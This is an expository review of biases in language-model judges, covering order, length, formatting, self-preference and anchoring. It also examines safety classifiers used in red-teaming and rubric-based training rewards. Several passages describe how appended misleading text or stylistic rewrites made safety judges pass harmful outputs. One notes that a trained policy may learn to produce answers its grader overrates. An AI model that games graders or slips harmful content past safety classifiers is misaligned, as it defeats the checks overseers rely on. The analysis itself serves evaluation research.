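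Such ties can change the result of a whole benchmark. Suppose a new model and an old one each answer 100 questions, and the judge always sees the new model's answer first. The judge prefers the new model's answer in either order on 20 questions and the old model's on another 20. On the other 60, it picks whichever answer comes first. The new model appears to win 80 to 20. After the judge compares each pair again in the opposite order, the models are level, with 20 wins each and 60 ties.

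The strongest recent judges still have some order bias, though less than earlier ones. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices strayed from an even split between the two positions. The deviation was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, with built-in reasoning switched off for the last two. This measure can miss order bias, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others may still split its choices evenly. When the two answers were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 percent of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

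The rate also depends on the task. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between two summaries and could not declare a tie. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 24 percent of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53 percent. A judge choosing at random would flip half the time, so a rate clearly above 50 percent suggests a systematic preference for a position. The direction can vary too. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries, while *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no order bias in the same model on answers to factual questions. A developer therefore can't assume that an order bias measured on one task holds for safety comparisons.

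*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that order bias is now negligible, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it tested this with two identical answers, which even the judges of 2023 recognised as ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models in that test, was among the most biased judges when Norman and colleagues gave it pairs of different answers.

Researchers have not settled what causes position bias. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the left-to-right architecture, in which each word can draw only on earlier ones. The usual correction is still to judge both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. This removes a constant preference for one position but doesn't establish which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes that when swapping the order flips the verdict, the two verdicts favor different answers, so if one answer is correct,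 exactly one verdict is right.

Counting a verdict as a tie when it flips with the order of the answers therefore discards some correct verdicts. Soumik tested this on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks more attractive. When GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders and flips were counted as ties, its agreement with the human labels fell from 73.4 to 62.3 percent. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because every LLMBar pair has a winner and a tie counts as a mistake. In training, a tie would leave that pair without a preference. That is better than a preference based on position, but developers may most need a verdict on close calls about safety.

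### Length

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, so a test of length bias has to add words without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and put the rephrased version in front of the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list with every point repeated. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time.

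Recent studies disagree about how much length bias remains. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they caution that they used only one judging prompt. Soumik tested judges on pairs in which a model had expanded an answer to nearly three times its length without adding facts, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time.

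The correlation probably misses some of the bias. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was only 0.010 in the study by Norman and colleagues, yet Xu and colleagues found that it chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content every time. It penalised obvious filler but favoured text that seemed substantive, such as an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information.

Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges on sets of 30 answers, each built from true and false statements. They made exactly five answers in each set fully correct and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality. Ranking the answers by Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts put only half of the fully correct ones in the top five, and ranking them by GPT-4o-mini's put 56 percent there. Rankings by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 put all of them there, although Opus judged only one set. The problem is thus concentrated in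 cheap judges, which developers can most easily afford to run millions of times.

A plausible cause is that length usually does go with quality, and a weak judge keeps using the clue where it fails. The common correction estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. Xu and colleagues show why this is harder than it looks. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is:

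P = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 otherwise, c is the judge's bonus for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first position. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a plain one by 2 points on this scale. It may be 2 points better, or 1 point better with a bonus of 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts for this pair and every other, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate quality from bias. On 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about c, even after the researchers increased the number of comparisons 26 times.

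The usual estimate avoids this problem by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. When that assumption is wrong, correcting for length makes the ranking less accurate. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. After the correction, the ranking recovered 43 percent of the best summaries, down from 52 percent.

Xu and colleagues' solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and have the judge compare them. Because the two versions are equal in quality, the verdicts measure the bonus directly. Developers could do the same with safety advice, but they would have to make sure that the two versions were equally safe, since an extra sentence about when to call an ambulance adds useful content.

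### Tracing order and length bias inside the judge

When a judge gives a wrong verdict, it may be unable to tell which answer is better, or the model may contain that information but the information may not reach the output. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examined this in open models, where researchers can read and edit activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing a text.

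On the adversarial part of LLMBar, 50 judges matched the human label 48.3 percent of the time. Averaging over both orders of the answers lowered this to 45.6 percent, because order bias had been hiding some of the length bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a judge's activations as input, to predict the human label. The probe was right 84.6 percent of the time, without any change to the judge.

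That number greatly overstates how much information about quality the probe found, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9 percent on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6 percent, against 50.7 percent for a control with shuffled labels. So the activations did contain some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

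The researchers also edited activations in 41 judges as they ran. Edits a little past the middle of the network could already reverse a verdict. The researchers also found pathways that carried order and length bias and could switch them off, which offers a way to correct these biases without a second call. This shows that the biases arise inside the network, not just from how a judge phrases its verdict.

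The safety gains look small so far. On pku-safe, a set of human preferences about safe replies, averaging the judge's verdicts over both answer orders gave 60.8 percent accuracy, and the probe gave 64.7 percent. The probe gave no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. It also needs human labels for training, and it needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial judges don't have.

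### Style and formatting

Soumik isolated the effect of formatting by showing judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Each version appeared in both positions. On the scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting affected every judge in the study more than order did.

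The judges would be right to prefer markdown if readers found it clearer, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide. The judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

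Google's October 2026 guidance offers one explanation, a halo effect in which polished writing raises a judge's scores for unrelated qualities such as accuracy (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Google recommends using a separate judge for each criterion. Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging, and found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4.

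Stripping out markdown leaves other kinds of style, such as tone, and safety judges have proved sensitive to apologies. Layout can also matter for safety in medical advice, because a warning in a clear list may be easier to notice than one in the middle of a paragraph.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers one about 25 points higher. They did not conclude that the judges were biased towards themselves, because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models.

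A strong model may also show self-preference because it writes good answers, which a fair judge would often choose. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answers are known, using pairs in which only one answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, when the open model Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time.

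The two figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model's own answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and the model chooses it in all 96 and in 3 of the other 4. Then the model is correct 97 percent of the time when it chooses its own answer, but it still chooses that answer in three of the four pairs where it is wrong. Self-preference can be mostly justified on average and still be strong in the cases where a judge is needed to catch an error.

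Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that this test still mixes two things. If a judge got a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, and it might be fooled by anyone's wrong answer. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

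If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40 percent of the time, and another model's wrong answer 38 percent of the time, only 2 points are self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to 16 models and nine datasets from earlier studies. On average, it removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But Gemma 2 9B, for example, still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, where a panel of other models decided which answer was worse.

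This makes it less likely that judges generally recognise and favour their own writing, but a judge that cannot solve a problem can still reward wrong answers to it. Replacing the judge with a model from another company would help against self-preference, but it would not prevent these errors if the new judge has trouble with the same questions.

Self-preference bias is harder to measure on open-ended tasks because there is no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models as reference judges, whose own biases could influence the result. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, so that quality could not explain a preference. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one dimension at a time reduced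 the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

The weak point is how Yang and colleagues defined "equally good". Two reference judges scored each answer from 0 to 10, and answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. But the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average. So some of these pairs were probably unequal, and a judge that chose its own answer may have had a good reason.

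The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) studied four families of open models from 2024, with judges that never scored their own answers. Each judge preferred its own family's answers more often than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The Yi judge, for example, looked neutral on its own because it preferred Yi answers in about half of its comparisons, but the other judges preferred the same answers only 42 percent of the time. Biases of this size are often larger than the differences between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

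Awuni and colleagues suggest that judges favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to the judges, per word, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. This is a correlation, and some of the effect remained. The standard correction is to use a judge from another family or a mixed panel, but changing the mix of judges still changed 18.5 percent of the pairwise results.

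### Deference to an earlier score

Many systems judge an answer more than once. A chatbot may revise a rejected draft, and the next judge may see the old score in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the old score affects the new verdict. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. They saw each text without any history, with a note that it was a revision, or with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the passing mark, so it contained no information about the text.

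With the history, all eight judges gave lower scores on average, although the drop for Llama 3.1 8B was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 moved from 5 towards 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

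The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where it means the pull of an initial number on a person's later estimate. The cause may be different in language models. The judges did not know that the earlier scores were random, and real scores would be evidence of quality, so using them isn't obviously irrational. But developers use a second judgment as an independent check, and if it partly copies the first, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

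Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem in a commercial system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with its rules. They asked GPT-4.1 to relabel 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6 percent when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11.3 percent when it could. They then showed it false labels for another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

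Telling the judge to ignore the history prevented that loss of accuracy on the second group of messages, but it did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the effect on the summary's score. The surest correction is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, which is easy when they are only record-keeping but harder when the judge has to read a whole conversation in which another model has already called a reply safe.

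## 2025: Safety judges meet outputs they were not validated on

Before developers rely on a safety judge, they usually compare its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of outputs. Later outputs can look quite different because they come from a newer model, deal with another subject, or answer a jailbreak that makes the model write in an unusual way. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It is a particular problem in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to see whether it will produce harmful content. Testers mainly report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, and they usually use a judge to decide which ones worked. Many of these judges are specialised classifiers like Llama Guard, fine-tuned only to tell harmful text from harmless text.

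### Changes of style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four specialised judges on 100 model outputs, half of them harmful according to a majority of three annotators. Another language model, instructed to keep the meaning, rewrote each output as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99 percent of the time, so the judges' verdicts should hardly have changed. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful outputs each judge called safe.

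| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful outputs when they were written as stories, raising its miss rate by 0.24. Overall accuracy can hide such a change. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93 percent on the original outputs to 91 percent on stories, because it missed five more harmful outputs but wrongly flagged three fewer harmless ones. Eiras and colleagues also added text meant to mislead the judge, without removing the harmful content. One such addition made WildGuard classify all 50 harmful outputs as harmless, although it was the most accurate of the four judges on the original outputs.

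Rewriting a story may remove some of the practical detail that made it dangerous, and a yes-or-no human label might not show the loss. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving 600 replies unchanged and adding a short fixed text before or after them. The most effective addition changed 19.9 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4, a specialised judge, was most vulnerable to a different addition, which changed 12.3 percent of its verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2 percent of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard, another specialised judge.

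The grading prompt mattered as much as the model. The original prompt already told GPT-4o-mini to judge content, not tone, but a shorter one that asked only whether the reply contained specific and actionable harmful content cut the 19.9 percent to 1.7 percent. With the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed 46 percent of its verdicts on disinformation and none of its 17 verdicts on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an added sentence blends into harmful prose more easily than into harmful code. If so, judges may also be less reliable on bad medical advice.

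### Agreement with people does not imply robustness

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven general-purpose models on judging which of two answers was safer, or whether they tied. The dataset had 2,303 pairs of answers on subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and toxic language. In one test, the two answers were identical except for an apology added to one, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, for a net preference of 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o's net preference was 83 points. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

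Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology is usually a sign of a safe reply. These judges seem to have relied on that sign even when the reply still contained harmful content.

Comparing near-identical copies exaggerates the problem because the judge has no other differences to consider. A more realistic test used answers from two different models, added an apology to every answer from one of them, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The largest shift was 15 points, again for GPT-4 Turbo, which is enough to make one of two equally safe models look clearly safer. Swapping the order of the answers moved win rates by up to 29 points.

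The judges matched the annotators' majority verdict on 62 to 71 percent of the pairs. Llama 3 70B agreed most often, yet it preferred the apologetic copy by 66 points. Command R Plus agreed least often and barely reacted to an apology, a false citation or extra length, although the order of the answers moved its win rates by 13 points. A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. If most of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that favours apologies will score well on it and then fail on answers that apologise and comply anyway.

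The agreement figures probably understate how well the judges recognised safety. The researchers encouraged annotators to choose the higher-quality answer when both were equally safe, but told the judges to call such pairs a tie. The annotators also had detailed training in what counted as safe. Every judge agreed with the annotators on less than 60 percent of the self-harm pairs, though there were only 108 of them.

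Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel had three members, chosen partly because two of them had opposite order biases. It was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts.

### Near-chance accuracy on outputs that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform close to random chance when they assess the outputs of attacked models. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark, and gave them to four open models, directly and with several kinds of attack. They collected 6,642 human labels on the outputs and compared them with the verdicts of four specialised judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier. The main test used 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, so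 guessing would score 50 percent.

The judges' accuracy depended on the attack, the model under attack and the subject, and these factors interacted. When the researchers put harmful requests directly to the models, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58 percent of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one was between 48 and 64 percent, depending on the attack.

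These figures come from a filtered set of outputs, so they do not describe the judges' accuracy on ordinary traffic. Before anyone labelled an output, the researchers ran a fifth judge, a classifier called StrongREJECT, and kept only the outputs it flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which are common and easy to judge. StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless output that remained.

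As an invented example, suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. A judge flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 60 of the harmless ones, so it is right about 930 outputs, or 93 percent. Researchers then build a balanced test from the 150 flagged outputs, using 60 harmful and 60 harmless ones. A second judge that makes the same mistakes as the first will flag all 120 and score 50 percent, even though its accuracy on all 1,000 outputs is also 93 percent.

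LLM judges' mistakes overlap, though they aren't identical. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right only 17 percent of the time on outputs that the other three had all judged wrongly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in outputs that had not been filtered this way. Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of harm, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the same 30, compared with about 3 expected if the two judges' errors were independent. This overlap is a reason not to treat agreement among judges as proof that they are right.

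Without the filter, labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget, because one of the attacks can produce up to 10,000 outputs for a single request. The filter also suits the narrower question of how many flagged outputs are real successes, which is useful to know because red-teamers count flagged outputs as successes.

The paper's percentages are the wrong way round. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent, but the counts work out at 21.6 percent harmful and 78.4 percent harmless. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also says that labels became less common toward the harmful end of its scale. Nearly four in five of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged were therefore harmless by the human labels, which gives it a precision of 21.6 percent on this collection. A different mix of attacks would give a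 different figure.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on what the labels mean. Annotators scored outputs from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. They were judging whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful, and a judge that labeled them safe would be marked wrong even if they posed little danger.

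Other studies found much better agreement on outputs not selected in this way. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 93 percent of 200 outputs sampled across three models and three benchmarks. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one annotator on whether replies in English, Chinese or a mix of the two complied unsafely. A safety judge can work well on a broad sample and still be little better than chance on the cases that another judge gets wrong.

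### Correcting an attack success rate for precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a simple correction for false alarms:

corrected attack success = reported attack success × precision

Suppose testers send a model 200 harmful requests and keep one reply to each. The judge flags 80 of them as harmful, so the reported attack success rate is 40 percent. Reviewers read those 80 replies and find that only 40 are harmful, so the judge's precision is 50 percent and the corrected rate is 20 percent.

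But nobody has read the other 120 replies. If 30 of them are harmful, the attack succeeded 70 times, and the true rate is 35 percent. The corrected figure is 15 points too low, while the original was only 5 points too high. The judge's 40 false alarms had slightly more than made up for its 30 misses, and the correction removed only the false alarms. The full calculation has a second term:

true rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × share of unflagged replies that are harmful

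With these numbers, the result is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.35. Multiplying the flagged share by precision omits the second term, so estimators that correct both kinds of error also need human labels for some unflagged replies.

The same thing happens with real data. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked a judge's verdicts on 270 responses. The judge had made 10 false alarms and missed 26 harmful responses, and its precision was 94.4 percent. By those figures, it flagged 179 responses (66.3 percent), while the experts found 195 harmful (72.2 percent). Scaling by precision lowers the judge's figure to 62.6 percent, further from the experts'. The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds, which fits the judge's tendency to undercount here. It also reports a false-negative rate of 9.6 percent, but that is the 26 misses divided by all 270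 responses. The judge missed 13.3 percent of the harmful ones.

False alarms distort results most when an attack makes many attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs, with independent errors. If a model gives 100 harmless outputs to a request, the judge has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one. The attack would appear to work on most requests without producing anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

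The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If each output has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 67 percent. The real chance may be lower, because a judge that misclassifies one answer may misclassify similar answers to the same request for the same reason.

They also released a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70 percent. This makes comparisons between attacks more dependable but leaves out the subjects where judges most need to improve.

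### Error rates measured on one set and applied to another

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for the panel of LLM judges used in an industry benchmark. On a labelled set, the panel passed 16.4 percent of the responses that broke the safety standard and flagged 37.9 percent of those that did not. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65 percent of responses to jailbreaks.

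The panel's error rates cannot have been the same in the benchmark. If the panel had flagged 37.9 percent of acceptable responses there too, it would have flagged at least that share of all responses, even if the models never broke the standard. It flagged a smaller share, so solving for the true share of violations with those error rates gives an impossible minus 42 percent.

The likely explanation is that the two sets of responses differ. The labelled set had 859 responses to attacks built from 15 requests, while the benchmark used 264 requests and a different group of models. The labelled set may have contained more borderline responses and fewer plain refusals. One person also labelled most of the labelled set, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

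This makes the benchmark's main result harder to interpret. The share of responses flagged as unsafe rose from 11.08 percent for plain requests to 18.65 percent for jailbreaks. If the panel raises more false alarms on unusual text, some of that increase is judge error. Maple and colleagues grade each system relative to a reference system, which removes judging errors common to all systems, but they acknowledge that errors may vary by system and attack.

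*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests safety in Chinese, also found that judges had more trouble with altered requests. It compared the judges' verdicts with reference labels that a model had helped produce and experts had checked in samples. Disagreement with these labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and risk category when the original requests were altered.

Judges can also raise many false alarms on responses to harmless requests. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. People found 45 harmful responses, while the judges flagged 352. The paper reports that the judges missed 42 percent of the harmful responses, so only about 26 of their flags were correct, a precision of roughly 7 percent. Many of the false alarms were responses that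 contained sensitive words. An estimate of a judge's precision based on jailbreaks could therefore be far off for ordinary traffic.

### Frontier models as safety judges

The strongest models of 2026 might avoid many of these errors, but tests of them as safety judges are still few and small. Lee and colleagues trained models with Jev as the judge, then had two people label 200 of the models' replies. Ten replies that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten. A second judge was more useful where Jev was uncertain. GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful replies in that group, but it wrongly flagged 58.1 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged only 25.8 percent of the harmless replies.

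The ten replies were in the test because another judge had already passed them, which makes the one-in-ten result less alarming. The human labels are also uncertain. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21 and never both called any of the ten harmful, so the frontier models may have been right to pass some of them.

Frontier judges did well in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests whether models recognise and respond to risks in the physical world. On one of its two tracks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed only 3 of the 51 responses that two experts had failed. However, the judges received reference answers, so they did not have to find the hazards themselves.

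Judges are also much more reliable on some safety questions than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports kappas of around 0.9 for several judges on whether a reply refuses. Agreement on whether a reply is safe was moderate to high in some harm categories and close to zero in others, although a low kappa can partly reflect how rare unsafe replies are.

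Psychological safety may be one of the harder areas. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found that frontier judges disagreed on the measures most critical to safety. One judge rated a dangerous reply exemplary, although the user had the means of self-harm at hand. Averaging the judges' scores left part of that error in the final result, and a developer who looked only at the average might never notice that one judge had rated the reply so highly. The evidence is preliminary because the paper relies on corrections by a single psychologist and promotes its own judge.

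## 2025: Rubrics turn open-ended quality into a training reward

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole reply has to choose its own criteria and how to weigh them. In 2025, researchers increasingly gave the judge a rubric with criteria written for each prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards had already split safety into small propositions, but they used the same propositions for every request of a given type.

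One prompt in a Scale AI training set is about a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 would need this medical knowledge. With the rubric, the judge only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq, which even a small model may be able to do.

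Rubrics can also give a finer signal than a pass-or-fail check. If eight answers to a hard question all fail such a check, GRPO gets no training signal from them, but a rubric can still separate an answer that gets five things right from one that gets two. People can also read the criteria and change their weights, which is much harder with a reward model trained on preferences. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, adds that rubrics can help even where an answer key exists, for instance by penalising a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer through spurious reasoning.

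### From criteria to a number

Mahmoud and colleagues give the reward in a form that covers both wanted properties and faults:

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (wanted properties) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (faults)] / Σ |wₖ| (all criteria)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, which is negative for a fault, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds the property in the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for each wanted property it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has. An exact-match check in mathematics is the special case with one criterion of weight 1.

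Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed some paracetamol tablets. An invented rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to call a poison line at once, 3 for asking how many tablets are missing, 2 for plain language and −4 for advising the parent to make the child vomit. A plain-language reply includes the advice to call at once and doesn't mention vomiting, but leaves out the question about the tablets. Avoiding the vomiting advice counts as 4 points earned, so the reward is (5 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 11/14, or about 0.79.

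If the judge wrongly credits the missing question, the reward rises to 14/14, or 1. If the group's seven other replies are all correctly scored at 11/14, GRPO reinforces the falsely credited reply as strongly as it would a real improvement. The advantage would be the same if the criterion were worth only 1 point, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

A weighted sum also lets a reply's strengths offset a dangerous error. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but advises vomiting scores 10/14, while one that only tells the parent to call the poison line, in language too technical to earn the other 2 points, scores 9/14.

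### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics make better training rewards than a judge's overall score. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each labeled "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

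The researchers turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted share of criteria met. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained other policies on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, on a score from a judge that could see the reference answer, and on four criteria that were the same for every prompt.

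The implicit version did best overall, ahead of the weighted formula. Compared with the plain score from 1 to 10, it achieved relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and of 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is firmer evidence because those questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini overrates.

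Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Another experiment trained on HealthBench's own conversations, with 1,000 held out for testing, and helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
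| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone 8.1, and the two together 12. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat the judge with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they describe it as significantly better. A developer who already has good reference answers can therefore get much of the benefit without a rubric.

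The researchers also expected rubrics to make small judges more useful. When Qwen-7B was the judge, the policy scored 26.7 percent with a rubric and 22.0 percent without one. For Qwen-14B, the scores were 25.0 and 24.9 percent. The benefit did not shrink steadily as judges grew.

Penalties for common mistakes made no difference. Policies scored 37.2 percent with or without the pitfall criteria, and 38.8 percent when the researchers removed the criteria's importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty predicting which mistakes another model will make. The wording may also have contributed. They say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit, but the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a failure to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. In the explicit version, where pitfalls have a positive weight of 0.9, a judge that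 applied this criterion literally would reward the omission.

### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. The conversations are short and mostly synthetic, so they may lack real patients' odd phrasing and changes of subject.

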